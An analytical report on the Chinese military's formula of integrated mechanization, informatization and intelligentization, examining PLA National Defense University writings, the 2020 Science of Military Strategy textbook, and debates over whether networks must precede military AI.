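# The PLA National Defense University on integrating mechanization, informatization and intelligentization

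## What does the formula mean, and where did it come from?

"Integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization" (机械化信息化智能化融合发展) is the Chinese Communist Party's instruction to its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), on how to modernize. The PLA is to keep acquiring engines, armour, ships and missiles, connect them through information technology, and build artificial intelligence into them, all as a single effort. The Party's Central Committee approved the wording at its Fifth Plenum in late October 2020, in a proposal for the next five-year plan, and the state news agency published the full text on 3 November. CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party on Drawing* (2020), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, renders the formula, one clause of a very long document, as "accelerate integrated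 development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization". The same sentence ends with a goal for 2027, the PLA's hundredth year.

The clause is easy to miss in English. Xinhua's *China to accelerate modernization of national defense, armed forces* (2020) has "a mechanized, informationized and smart military", without the word "integrated". A commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute has "mechanisation and informationisation of intelligence integration", which is hard to make sense of. In Chinese the three terms share the ending 化 (*hua*, "-ization"), and writers shorten the set to 三化, the "three -izations".

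### The three terms

Mechanization means equipping forces with engines, armour, aircraft, ships and missiles in place of muscle power. An infantry unit mechanizes, for example, when it switches from marching to riding in tracked fighting vehicles. The Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (2019) listed one such vehicle, the 04A, among the armour in that October's parade in Beijing, and took the whole column as a sign of the army's progress.

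Informatization means linking sensors, commanders and weapons through information technology. For example, the crew of a tank with a computer and a data link can fire on a target that someone else has found. *中國大陸「機械化信息化智能化融合發展」之研究* (莊, 陳 and 徐, 2022), a study of the formula by three Taiwanese officers in Taiwan's air force journal, repeats a press claim that such tanks improved reaction time, first-shot accuracy and overall effectiveness several times over, but gives no test data for it.

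Intelligentization means building artificial intelligence and autonomy into weapons, command and support. For example, in December 2020 the PLA's newspaper printed a sequence of control modes for unmanned boats. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, translates the sequence in its issue *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*. A person first operates the boat directly, then only assists it, and then only authorizes what it does. In the next mode the boat is fully autonomous, and in the last it also adapts itself.

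### The institutions

The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands the PLA. It oversees the PLA National Defense University (NDU) in Beijing, which trains senior officers, and the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), a separate research institution whose staff wrote much of the best-known commentary on the formula.

The United States and Taiwan each have a National Defense University too, so the name alone does not identify a PLA source. Wuthnow (2020), who testified in *Projecting Strength in a Time of Uncertainty* that the Party had long treated 2020 as a milestone for the PLA, was at the American university, and two of the three Taiwanese officers serve at Taiwan's. Bylines do not always show where a writer works. On 8 December 2020, PLA Daily (2020) ran an article on the "basic principles" of the formula by Yuan Yi, Zhu Feng and Zhang Yujun without naming their employer.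 It placed the authors of a strategic management article on the same page at an NDU college, which makes that article NDU writing, but that article does not discuss the formula. This is not enough evidence to count the "basic principles" article as NDU writing.

### From the 1950s to 2022

General Xu Qiliang, then a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, wrote in the *People's Daily* of 26 November 2020 that the PLA's modernization goal in the 1950s was mainly mechanization. According to Xinmin Weekly, the ground forces had only limited motorization and the beginnings of mechanization for the first twenty years after 1949, and a large share of the infantry still went on foot. 莊 and colleagues say the army did not enter even the motorized age until the 1980s, and they attribute the delay to a backward farming economy, slow industrialization and the large size of the land forces.

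The Gulf War of 1991 changed Chinese planners' goals. According to NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, they studied how the US Army had used technology in the war and began to prepare for "local wars under high-tech conditions". Under Hu Jintao, who led the Party from 2002 to 2012, this became "local wars under conditions of informatization". Xu dates the goal of an informatized army to the 1990s.

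The government's defence white papers then gradually brought the two aims together. 莊 and colleagues, who reviewed the series, found no clear reference to any of the -izations in the 1995 and 1998 editions, and only a general call for better equipment in 2000. In 2002 the government gave the PLA the "dual historical task" of completing both mechanization and informatization. It also asked for "leapfrog development", which means moving to a later stage of modernization without first completing the earlier one. The 2004 and 2006 editions described "compound" development (复合发展), in which mechanization was the foundation, informatization took the lead, and each was to advance the other. The 2008 and 2010 editions kept the term and added a target date of 2020, by which the PLA should basically achieve mechanization and make major progress in informatization. Hu repeated the target in his speech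 to the 2012 Party Congress. Xinhua's *China to boost full military IT application* (2012), which reported the speech, translated informatization as "IT application".

Artificial intelligence first entered this scheme as a late phase of informatization rather than as a separate third process. In June 2017, The Strategy Bridge's *数字化*, an essay on Chinese military thinking about AI, reported the view of Major General Wang Kebin, a former director of the General Staff's informatization department, that China's "information revolution" was passing from digitalization to networking and now to intelligentization.

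In October 2017 Xi gave intelligentization separate standing in his report to the Nineteenth Party Congress. The report has the phrase 加快军事智能化发展, "speed up the development of military intelligentization", and ties it to joint operations based on networked information systems. The Taiwanese scholar 謝 quotes the sentence in Chinese, and so do 莊 and colleagues. Some English-language accounts nevertheless leave intelligentization out of the 2017 Congress. Pekingnology, for example, reports that Xi first named it as a guideline for the PLA in July 2020. The mistake is understandable, because Xi's targets for 2020 are in a different sentence, which covers mechanization, informatization and "strategic capabilities". English summaries tend to quote only that sentence, as Zhao (2020) did in *Chinese general* for the state newspaper *China Daily*. The 2017 report sets no deadline for intelligentization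 and has no formula joining it to mechanization and informatization.

The white paper of July 2019 was cautious about timing, describing war as evolving quickly towards its informatized form, with intelligentized war only beginning to appear. The full formula was in print by 12 September 2019, when the PLA's newspaper carried an article by Yuan Yi, Guo Yonghong and Bai Guangwei whose title asks how mechanization, informatization and intelligentization are to achieve "integrated development" (融合发展), the exact phrase used the following year. According to the summary by 莊 and colleagues, the article argued that machines and networks mostly strengthen the body and the senses, whereas AI strengthens cognition and then further amplifies the other two. A second article, on 10 October, argued that informatized weapons need mechanized platforms under them, and that intelligentized weapons need both.

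The idea was public about a year before the plenum. Yuan Yi, who helped introduce it, also co-wrote two of the newspaper's explanations after the plenum. It is unclear from the published texts whether such articles contributed to the leadership's wording or followed guidance already circulating within the system.

Xi adopted the formula on 30 July 2020, when he told a Politburo study session on military modernization to speed up the integrated development of all three. The Fifth Plenum, which met from 26 to 29 October, wrote it into Party policy. In March 2021 the legislature carried the Proposal's language over into the five-year plan (Hart, Glaser and Funaiole 2021, *China’s 2027 Goal Marks the PLA’s Centennial, Not an Expedited Military Modernization*). Xi kept the formula in his report to the Twentieth Party Congress in October 2022 but changed the 2020 verb, "accelerate" (加快), to "persist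 in" (坚持). He separately called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces.

### Xu Qiliang's ranking, and what "integrated" adds

Xu's article of November 2020 matters because of his rank, and because he put the three in order. In the translation by Pekingnology, development is to be "mechanization-based, informatization-led and intelligentization-directed". Most of this was old. The white papers of 2004 and 2006 had already made mechanization the foundation and informatization the lead, and Xu's ranking sets a third term on top of them. Platforms carry everything else, networks set the pace of present work, and AI is where the force is heading. Xu also wanted "highly developed mechanization and higher levels of informatization" to continue while the PLA takes up AI, so neither of the older programmes closes. (How far AI may run ahead of them is a matter of dispute among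 PLA writers.)

莊 and colleagues, summing up Chinese commentary, call intelligentization the "core" (核心) of the three. "Core" is stronger than Xu's "direction" and could lead readers to think that AI already gets top budget priority.

The change from "compound" to "integrated" is harder to define. Compound development meant two programmes running side by side, each helping the other, and integration is supposed to be closer than that. Chinese commentators insist that 融合, literally "fusion", is neither mixing nor compounding, and describe a progression from "you are you, I am I" to "you are me, I am you". This description is too vague to guide decisions about what equipment to buy. The contrast is also less clear than they suggest because, according to 莊 and colleagues, the government had already asked for the "organic integration" (有机融合) of mechanization and informatization in its 2010 white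 paper. The clearer change in 2020 is that there are three programmes to plan together, and the newest is to start before the older ones are finished.

Yuan, Zhu and Zhang, in PLA Daily, offer something more usable, because they give cases in which one -ization removes an obstacle in another:

- AI helps mechanization through smart manufacturing, where software takes over part of the experts' work and production becomes more flexible.
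- AI helps informatization when algorithms sift battlefield data that human analysts cannot get through in time. Their example is the American programme of "algorithmic warfare".
- Informatization helps mechanization when engineers test an aircraft's shape by computer simulation and depend less on wind tunnels.

The later stages also depend on the earlier ones. They argue that the new generation of AI cannot break through without the computing power and data that informatization supplies, and that weak machinery holds back both informatization and intelligentization. They also reject the view that mechanization is simple, low-end work, since it includes hypersonic aircraft and deep-sea submersibles. 王 (2024), in *机械化信息化智能化融合发展的内在逻辑*, writing from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (also not NDU), describes the relationship as a historical pattern. In this account, the machine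 age produced the computer, which then expanded what machines could do, and the information age produced AI, which is now expected to do the same for information systems.

Yuan and co-authors want mechanization, informatization and intelligentization to be integrated in force structure, training and logistics as well as in equipment. They recall that Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, foresaw a "military technical revolution" in 1979, and that the Pentagon later dropped the word "technical" because new weapons bring a major gain only when combined with new tactics, doctrine and organization.

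The article acknowledges that a military budget is finite, so more money for one programme means less for the others. Badly managed competition could leave the PLA with less than the three programmes should produce together, which the article writes as 1+1+1<3. It recommends identifying the programme that would add most to combat power in the coming period and favouring it. It cites an American plan of 1992 that named eleven key technologies, eight of them close to informatization and three to mechanization. Integrating the three programmes therefore does not mean funding them equally, but the article does not say which should come first in China's budget now.

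### "Basically" mechanized

On 26 November 2020, the day Xu's article appeared, the Defence Ministry spokesman Ren Guoqiang announced that "through long-term efforts" the PLA had "basically" achieved mechanization and had made major progress in informatization. The announcement matched the 2020 target almost word for word and came on time. Hart and colleagues read it as closing the first phase of Xi's modernization plan, which then needed a new short-term goal. Pekingnology notes that only sixteen months earlier, the official position in the 2019 white paper was that the PLA still had to complete mechanization.

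The qualifier (基本) is imprecise. Neither Xi's 2017 target nor Ren's sentence contains a figure, and the editors at CSET observe that the plenum's Proposal has no quantitative measures either, so an outsider has no threshold against which to check the claim. Huanqiu's *枢密院十号:“这表明解放军能应对任何挑战”* reports that Wu Qian, also a ministry spokesman, said that from 2016 to 2020 the PLA eliminated its first-generation equipment but only reduced its second-generation equipment, and that third-generation models now make up the main body. This is compatible with Ren's statement, but it means that a force can count as mechanized while some of its machines are well out of date.

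PLA commentators were less satisfied than the ministry. Eighteen days before the announcement, Wu Zhizhong, a researcher at AMS, wrote that the PLA's mechanized and informatized development was "not sufficient" and that its intelligent development had only just started. Twelve days after it, Yuan, Zhu and Zhang were still warning in PLA Daily that incomplete mechanization could become a bottleneck. They gave the example of aero-engines, where too little independent research and investment would hold back China's military aviation as a whole. Outside China, the Heritage Foundation's *Chinese Party Sets Bold Military Goal* interpreted the new plan as requiring a "fully mechanized and informationized" PLA by 2027, which would leave mechanization unfinished for another seven years. However, the word "fully" is Heritage's, and the Proposal calls on the PLA to accelerate without defining completion.

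## What have National Defense University authors written about it?

NDU's most important text on the subject is the *Science of Military Strategy* (战略学), a textbook that teaches senior officers how to plan and direct a war. NDU released a revised edition in August 2020, and one paragraph in it deals directly with mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. A few NDU officers have also written about intelligentized war under their own names, mostly in 2018 and 2019, before the Party adopted the formula of integrating the three. Public NDU writing on the formula itself is scarce.

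### The textbook of August 2020

AMS and NDU both publish books called *Science of Military Strategy*, so it is easy to credit a quotation to the wrong institution. The AMS editions date from 1987, 2001 and 2013. NDU published its own in 1999 and 2015, and revised the 2015 edition in 2017 and 2020. Joel Wuthnow, an analyst at the American National Defense University, compared the 2017 and 2020 revisions in *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* (China Brief, 2021). PLA contacts had suggested to foreign researchers that NDU may now handle strategy while AMS concentrates on lower levels of war. If so, NDU's book may be the only one of the two that is updated again.

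Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, then NDU's deputy commandant, led the drafting team. He has spent much of his career teaching strategy and had served as acting deputy chief of staff of the South China Sea Fleet. By July 2023 he was NDU's president, according to *CV of Xiao Tianliang* (2023), published online by UPNM, Malaysia's defence university. One to three specialists wrote each chapter and Xiao's team coordinated the whole text, so in Wuthnow's judgement it reads as a single work. This matters when two chapters seem to disagree about AI, because the same team edited both.

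The book came out within about a month of Xi's speech of 30 July 2020 and about two months before the Fifth Plenum. At 452 pages, it was presumably almost finished when Xi spoke. The reasons for the revision that Wuthnow quotes from the postscript also predate the speech. They include the military reforms and a new version of the "military strategic guidelines", the PLA's formal strategy, which the Central Military Commission sets and has not published in recent years.

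Wuthnow dates the new guidelines to after the October 2017 Party Congress. NIDS found that the guidelines' name began to appear in the PLA's newspaper around January 2019, and judged that the Commission probably had intelligentized war in mind when it wrote them. Xiao's team may therefore have been working from guidance that reached NDU well before the public formula did. That would help explain why articles on integrating the three -izations were already in print in 2019.

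### What the textbook says about the three -izations

Xiao's team discusses the three together in one paragraph of Chapter 16, which covers strategic guidance for building the armed forces. The team assigns each a role, describes them as interdependent, and says combining them adds combat power. Xu Qiliang also gave each its own role when he ranked them that November, in remarks translated by Pekingnology. One paragraph is little space in so large a book, and the book's other material on AI better shows what NDU was teaching officers to expect.

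Much of that content is in the chapters on the individual services, most of which now list intelligentization among the capabilities the service has to develop. The 2017 section on naval equipment was about mechanized and informatized systems. In 2020 Xiao's team rewrote it to call for progress in research on "intelligentized equipment". A new chapter on the Joint Logistic Support Force, which the PLA created in September 2016, calls for "unmanned and intelligentized support capabilities" alongside more ordinary ones such as medical services, transport and war reserves. In both cases AI adds to existing work rather than replacing it.

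The chapter on war planning treats intelligentization as partly a problem of Party control, as well as a source of better weapons. It has a new section on wartime political work, meaning the Party's efforts to keep its own troops loyal and to weaken the enemy's will. The section warns that hostile psychological warfare and attempts to incite defections have grown "increasingly intense" in informatized and intelligentized wars. It calls for political officers to combine their work with information and network operations, including on social media platforms such as WeChat and Weibo.

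The book's general statements about war are harder to reconcile. In the postscript, the team describes a "major trend" in which the form of warfare is shifting from informatization to intelligentization. In Chapter 10, however, the PLA still has to plan for "informationized local wars", whose "intelligentized features" are "becoming steadily more apparent".

These statements are compatible if the postscript describes a direction and Chapter 10 describes the present. The textbook goes slightly further than the 2019 white paper, because it describes as partly visible what the white paper described as on the horizon.

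The postscript is still in some tension with the formula, because a shift "from" one form "to" another sounds like replacement, whereas the PLA is supposed to develop all three -izations together. But the postscript is about what wars will look like and the formula is about what the PLA should build, so a general can expect AI to decide the wars of the 2040s and still want more ships and better data links.

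The textbook's new "basic operational form" also suggests that AI did not yet dominate the PLA's idea of war. "Basic operational form" is the official term for the dominant way of fighting at a given time. In 2020 Xiao's team changed it from "integrated joint operations" to "multi-domain integrated joint operations", an advanced stage in which forces coordinate closely on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in cyberspace, across the electromagnetic spectrum and in the "cognitive domain", the minds of the people involved. AI would presumably help with this, but the definition is based on how many domains a commander can combine.

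Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, calls the 2020 edition a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized warfare "the dominant paradigm of future conflict". The postscript gives this some support for future wars, but Chapter 10 does not support it for the wars the PLA was preparing for in 2020. "Doctrinal" is also too strong a word for a textbook. Wuthnow's conclusion in China Brief, that the edition is "not a fundamental rethinking of China’s military strategy", fits the evidence better.

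### What changed between 2017 and 2020

The two editions are broadly similar in structure. The later one is ten pages longer and adds a chapter on joint logistics. But Marcus Clay and Roderick Lee compared the texts and counted more than 1,200 edits.

Intelligentization was one of several reasons for the revision, and many of the larger changes have little to do with AI. China Brief lists two new types of operation, one covering strategic reconnaissance and early warning and the other combat manoeuvre at sea, far from home. The chapter on the People's Armed Police, the paramilitary force that now includes the coast guard, changed more than almost any other part of the book's last third because the Party had reorganized the force since 2017.

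Clay and Lee also found that the 2020 edition drops the 2017 edition's warning against technology traps set by strong military powers. The worry was presumably that a richer rival could draw China into an expensive race for weapons it did not need or could not yet make. Keeping the warning would have been awkward in the 2020 edition, which now calls for intelligentized capabilities in nearly every service, because a sceptical officer could have quoted it against the whole programme.

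The deletion is weak evidence of a decision to stop worrying and spend, because it is one cut among more than a thousand and editors also drop sentences for more routine reasons. Caution also remained in Chinese military writing. 渡部 (2025), in *中国のAI 軍事革命（智能化戦争への挑戦）*, a Japanese survey that draws on CSET research, reports that Chinese defence experts worry about falling behind the United States and about relying on AI that is not dependable enough for a major war. They fear that AI could start or escalate a conflict, kill civilians or fire on their own side.

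### Who defined intelligentized war?

Individual NDU officers have been more specific, and more speculative, about what AI would do than the textbook, which a committee wrote. Of these officers, foreign studies most often quote Li Minghai, a senior colonel. Wang and Dotson (2019), in *The “Algorithm Game” and Its Implications for Chinese War Control*, identify him as deputy director of a centre for war and crisis response at NDU's National Security College.

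Li defines intelligentized war as "integrated warfare based on IoT (Internet of Things) systems", in which forces use intelligentized weapons, and methods suited to them, in seven domains: land, sea, air, space, electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive. The Internet of Things is the network of everyday or military objects that carry sensors and exchange data. NIDS traces the definition to Li's article in the PLA's newspaper on 6 November 2018. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a later study by Iida from the same Japanese institute, takes it from Li's 2019 piece in the journal *Qianxian*, so Li evidently used it more than once.

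渡部 gives nearly the same sentence in Japanese but credits it to Pang Hongliang, whose book on intelligentized war came out in Shanghai in 2018. If the book appeared before November, Li may have borrowed from Pang; if it appeared later, Pang may have borrowed from Li. Both may also have used an older source, or 渡部, who cites the NIDS researcher's work elsewhere, may have attached the wrong footnote.

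The author's biography for the Japanese edition of Pang's book describes Pang as a senior colonel and an associate professor at NDU's National Security College. Li holds the same rank and belongs to the same college, so it is reasonable to call the sentence an NDU definition, whoever wrote it first.

Li's definition also helps explain how mechanization, informatization and intelligentization are related. He begins with a network of connected objects rather than a robot or an algorithm. That network is a product of informatization, and the weapons on it are machines.

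### How AI is supposed to add combat power

According to the same biography, Pang published a book called *Intelligentized War* (智能化战争) in 2004. NIDS says the phrase began appearing in Chinese papers and newspapers around 2017, more than a decade later. Pang's argument, as summarized in notes on the Japanese edition, explains the link between informatization and intelligentization more clearly than the official formula does.

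It starts with the individual soldier, who once had to gather information and act on it alone. Real-time long-distance communication let soldiers report what they saw to a central command and act as one body. Better sensors then produced more and more data. Limited bandwidth was part of the problem, but even the data that reached the centre could be more than the people there could process, so software has to take over some of their work. The quality of the algorithms determines how much data a commander can use and how many unmanned aircraft one person can control.

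Suppose, for illustration, that one operator can control two drones and that better software raises this to ten. The same number of operators can now put five times as many drones into a fight, even though the drones are no faster and the radio link is no better. This illustrates the claim that combining the three adds combat power. It also shows the claim's limit, since the software would add nothing for an army that has only two drones per operator.

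Pang also argues that fear of mass death, above all from nuclear weapons, has restrained war, but that if machines do the fighting, fewer soldiers die and a government faces less political risk at home. According to the notes, the Kosovo war of 1999, with no American losses, spread the idea of a war without casualties. The Japanese publisher put "people-friendly" (人に優しい) in the title. This political argument is the weakest part of the case. People being bombed can still die when the attacker loses no one, and governments may well start wars more often if the political risk is lower.

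Li's own contribution was the "algorithm game" (算法博弈), the idea that opponents will compete through their algorithms. Wang and Dotson connect it with "war control", the Chinese term for managing a conflict so that it stays within limits and ends on acceptable terms. Li was therefore linking AI to a subject that had long interested NDU strategists. The textbook has a chapter on war control, and Xiao's CV from UPNM lists a book on it.

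Li also described how command would change, in three forms that Iida sets out:

- In human-machine decision making, people make the high-level choices that need creativity, and machines do the calculation, which they can do quickly and without tiring.
- A "cloud brain" connects scattered units, gathers their information and helps to command them. If an enemy attacks the network, it reconfigures itself and goes on working.
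- In neural-network decision making, AI has become self-aware enough to make strategic decisions with no human involvement at all.

The first describes a sensible division of labour, and the second is ambitious informatization with AI added. The third is speculation, which Li makes conditional on further technical advances, and it goes beyond what some other PLA authors would accept. In April 2019 a group at AMS insisted that people must keep the final say at the strategic level, however good AI becomes.

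### A break with the past, or another layer?

Li Minghai supports these predictions with a theory of history. He argues that the way people produce goods determines how they fight, so farming societies fought with swords and spears, industrial ones with tanks and aircraft, and information societies with networks. When AI becomes the main means of production, he concludes, intelligentized war must follow. Li Shijiang, Yang Ziming and Chen Fenyou, of NDU's Joint Operations College, had made a similar argument in the PLA's newspaper in July 2018, with technology as the main driver of change. They wrote that gunpowder made the old infantry and cavalry obsolete, steam power led to mechanized war, and AI will bring the next revolution.

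Iida places both arguments on the side of the PLA debate that emphasizes a break with earlier forms of war. Both are weak as history. Infantry kept fighting for centuries after gunpowder arrived, replacing pikes with muskets and then rifles, and the industrial armies that Li Minghai describes still depended on farmers for food and horses. New technology often changes the older parts of an army without removing them, which is closer to what the Party now means by integrated development than to the theory of successive ages.

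NDU has therefore not had a single position. Individual NDU authors wrote about a new age of war in 2018 and 2019, while the 2020 textbook described informatized war that was gradually taking on new features. This may be a real disagreement, but it may also come from the difference in format, since a newspaper article needs a striking idea and a textbook needs a general's approval.

The early case for combining mechanization, informatization and intelligentization came from outside the National Defense University. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the PLA Army Infantry College wrote about "three-way" fusion in March 2018, eighteen months before Yuan Yi's article of September 2019. The PLA's newspaper did not name Yuan's employer when it published the well-known "basic principles" article in December 2020, but the article is very probably AMS work. Iida places Yuan (whose name he spells "Yuan Yun")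 at AMS for a 2019 article with Zhang Yujun, who also co-wrote the 2020 article.

The public record contains little by NDU authors on the formula from 2021 to 2026. Xiao, who edited the textbook, gained more authority over teaching when he became president, but his promotion is not evidence of what he has taught about AI since.

### How much authority does this writing have?

The textbook has more authority than a newspaper article but less than an order. Wuthnow, in China Brief, calls the series "doctrinal teaching materials" and says the books are not themselves doctrine. Earlier editions were part of NDU's curriculum for commanders ranked senior colonel and above. Some of the textbook's judgements are probably based on secret documents, including the strategic guidelines. Censors approved the book before publication, so it is a good guide to what a senior officer could safely be taught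 in 2020.

Articles by Li Minghai and others deserve less weight. They too passed censorship, but this only means the ideas were acceptable to print. The PLA's newspaper has published officers who disagree with each other about how new intelligentized war is, so they can't all have been announcing policy.

Influence is harder to judge than status. For example, Li's 2018 definition lists the same seven domains as the textbook's account of multi-domain operations. Xiao's team may have taken the list from Li, who worked at the same university, but both could have taken it from the secret guidelines or from common PLA usage. Outsiders cannot read the guidelines, so they cannot tell whether a text shaped policy or repeated it.

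It is also uncertain how far the textbook's ideas reach down the chain of command. When Wuthnow wrote in 2021, the latest edition of NDU's companion volume on campaigns, the *Science of Campaigns* (战役学), was from 2006, long before intelligentization became official policy. In November 2020 the Central Military Commission issued a new outline for joint operations, which, unlike an NDU textbook, is an instruction to the forces. Wuthnow thought the outline might prompt NDU to revise the *Science of Campaigns*.

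## Must informatization come before intelligentization?

PLA writers broadly agree that AI needs data and networks, and that informatization supplies both. They differ on how much informatization an army needs before it adopts AI, and on whether AI lets a latecomer overtake a stronger rival. The official answer is to develop mechanization, informatization and intelligentization at the same time. NDU's textbook leans toward this view, but no known NDU text specifies how much informatization is enough.

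### Three positions

The case for putting informatization first is mostly technical. In PLA Daily (2019), Yang Yaohui argued that no army could yet make every machine as intelligent as a person. Simpler machines can still behave intelligently as a group, as a flock of birds does, but only if each can track what its neighbours are doing. Yang therefore called putting people and weapons online a "precondition" (先决条件) for an intelligent combat system. On the same page, Hu Jian, who had long worked on military exercises, complained that theories borrowed from foreign armies failed on the training ground. Hu wrote that the PLA had never fought a typical mechanized war and that its organization and command were still moving from mechanization to informatization. The newspaper gives no employer for either writer.

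Researchers at AMS made a more practical case in a series on military data in autumn 2019. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan 2021), a study for the American research organization CNA, reports that the researchers wanted central databases, common formats and open standards. But the series was meant to promote military AI, and neither Yang nor Hu asks the PLA to hold off on it. It is hard to find anyone who argues that the PLA should finish its networks before it starts on AI.

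The official position is that mechanization, informatization and intelligentization should advance together. Xu Qiliang, who ranked the three, also wanted the PLA to stop pursuing them one after another and integrate them instead. Yuan Yi, very probably of AMS, and various co-authors have made the fullest public argument for this.

Other writers see AI as a chance to leapfrog. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake [competitors] on the curve" (quoted in Bresnick, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, CSET, 2024). Dahm (2020) explains in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* that the phrase compares a change in technology's direction to a bend in the road, where a driver who turns more tightly can pass the car in front.

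"Leapfrog" can mean skipping a stage or passing a rival. China could pass the United States in military AI without skipping a stage, by building excellent networks first, and it could skip a generation of equipment and still be behind. Liu's remark is about passing a rival, so it does not show that he thought the PLA could do without informatization.

NDU authors mostly take a position between the official and the technical ones. The textbook describes the three -izations as interdependent, and Li Minghai's definition of intelligentized war starts from a network of connected objects. In October 2024, Chen Jianxi of NDU's Joint Operations College described AI as a way to combine large amounts of real-time information from several domains. For Chen, then, AI makes informatization more useful and does not replace it. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang,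 Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organization RAND, cites Chen's article as typical of PLA opinion.

Xia Wenxiang and Li Shanghua, of NDU's College of Military Management, came closest to an NDU argument for leapfrogging. They wrote in PLA Daily on 8 December 2020 that the path to a world-class army is not fixed, and that progress might come from a new theory, an institutional reform or a disruptive technology. They also noted that five Pentagon leaders had disagreed about whether AI, hypersonics or microelectronics should come first. But their subject was uncertainty in planning, and they did not say that the PLA could skip anything.

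### The official argument

The newspaper's article of 1 December 2020, which Pekingnology translates in part, gives the official reasoning. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines have become so complex that people struggle to design and control them.
2. Informatization has produced an "information explosion", with true and false data mixed together, and people struggle to turn it into anything useful.
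3. More machines and more networks will not solve either problem, and may make both worse.
4. AI can help to control the machines and sort the data, so the PLA should start using it now.

If this is right, it makes little sense to wait until informatization is finished, because an army that keeps adding sensors without better software only gives its overloaded analysts more data. The article also uses the war in Syria to show that the stages overlap. Cheap pickup trucks were used there alongside stealth aircraft, and home-made rockets alongside cruise missiles. An army that might face all of these at once has to prepare for weapons of different eras at the same time.

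*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025), a study by a Japanese colonel for the American NDU's press, reports that PLA writers in 2023 gave the same mixture of true and false information as a reason why military AI might fail. AI may relieve an overload of good data, but it does much less for an army whose data is bad, because an enemy's decoys can mislead an algorithm as well as an analyst.

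A week later Yuan Yi, Zhu Feng and Zhang Yujun set out their four principles for developing the three together: mutual support, change across the whole force, overall coordination and clear priorities. The problem they warned of, "1+1+1<3", can occur even when each programme succeeds. For example, the PLA could buy a good gun, a good radio network and good software for spotting targets from a drone. If the software reports positions in a format the gun's computer can't read, someone has to type them in by hand, which delays firing.

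Setting priorities means giving some things less, which conflicts with the aim of coordination to neglect nothing, including the mechanization that Yuan and co-authors feared would become a bottleneck. They warn against spreading money evenly, like a sprinkling of pepper (撒胡椒面), but give no way to measure which programme would add most combat power. A planner choosing between new data links and new AI software could quote the article in favour of either. Their point that AI depends on informatization is close to what Yang had argued in 2019.

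Wu Zhizhong of AMS admitted in November 2020 that the PLA's mechanization and informatization were insufficient. But he wrote that the technology gap is not so big this time, whereas China started far behind in earlier military revolutions, which the West led. He took that autumn's fighting between Azerbaijan and Armenia, in which drones destroyed tanks and artillery one after another, as a possible sign of what was coming.

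Wu's reply is a reason to invest in AI early, but the PLA would still need networks, because being only slightly behind in algorithms doesn't make up for being far behind in data links. Wu also worked at a centre for political work, so he has no special authority on the technology. Five months earlier, Dahm had found that all the Chinese military scholars he cited thought China was well behind the United States in military AI.

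In his 2024 history, Wang Huaimin (王怀民), a computer scientist at the National University of Defense Technology, describes each stage as "breeding" (孕育) the next. He adds that the human role changes, with people first outside a system of informatized machines, then inside it as AI spreads, and finally above it. His account suggests that a stage has to be advanced before it can produce the next, but not that it has to be finished. However, he is describing how technologies developed across the world, and an army can buy or copy a technology it did not develop, so his account offers little guidance on the order in which the PLA should buy technologies.

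Some scholars would not treat intelligentization as a separate stage. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, two civilian academics in Beijing, argue in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (2020) that AI improves the units, structure and speed of an informatized force. They call the result "informatized war based on intelligent units". Dahm read several PLA authors as holding much the same view. On this view, the dispute over sequence is partly about labels, and it is more useful to ask what a particular piece of equipment needs to work.

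### An old vehicle, step by step

The article of 1 December mentions one such case. After an upgrade, it says, some old combat platforms can work by remote control alongside crewed ones. It gives no details, so suppose that the platform is an old tank and that engineers convert it in five steps:

1. **Make the machine controllable.** Mechanics repair the engine and fit motors that work the steering, throttle and brakes. This needs no data link, but nothing later will work if the engine does not.
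2. **Drive it from a distance.** Cameras send pictures to an operator, who sends commands back. This needs a fast and reliable link from the first metre.
3. **Let software do some of the driving.** An on-board computer avoids obstacles and the operator only chooses the destination. The link can now carry less data and fail for short periods.
4. **Team it with a crewed tank.** The two vehicles share their positions and targets. This needs a link and a format that both computers can read.
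5. **Let software choose targets.** The old tank could do this with no link at all, but then nobody could stop it from firing at the wrong one.

A remotely driven tank needs a fast, reliable link to its operator. At 36 kilometres an hour, the tank covers ten metres a second. If the picture takes a quarter of a second to reach the operator and the command takes another quarter to return, the tank travels five metres before it responds, even if the operator reacts instantly. Jamming could lengthen the delay or cut the link.

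So informatization has to come first for remote driving and for teamwork. It matters less once the tank can steer itself, because AI can then make up for a poor network. Some of the Chinese experts in Bresnick's review recommend more autonomy for this reason, and Wang and colleagues think autonomy could eventually reduce the need for constant, heavy data traffic. But training the software takes a good deal of driving data, which someone has to collect, store and label first.

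The example also shows why reusing old equipment may not be worth the money. A tank designed for a crew carries armour and space for people who are no longer in it, and it still needs fuel and mechanics. The PLA might do better to put the same software in a smaller, cheaper machine. But it already owns the tanks, and may be more willing to lose an old one with nobody inside.

### Can a faster missile make up for weaker networks?

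Better machinery can sometimes make up for poor information too. Yuan and co-authors list hypersonic aircraft, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, as advanced mechanization, but don't present them as a substitute for networks. However, a rough calculation shows how a hypersonic missile could partly substitute for a network.

Suppose a missile has to hit a ship 1,000 kilometres away. At 900 kilometres an hour, the flight takes 67 minutes. A ship steaming at 30 knots can move about 62 kilometres in that time, so the missile will probably need updates on the ship's position during the flight. At 5,400 kilometres an hour, the flight takes 11 minutes and the ship moves only about 10 kilometres, so the attacker can manage with an older position report and fewer updates.

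Speed also makes defense harder. Chinese experts in Bresnick's review say their country's hypersonic missiles are effective partly because they reflect little radar, fly fairly flat paths and give off less infrared, which can confuse American sensors.

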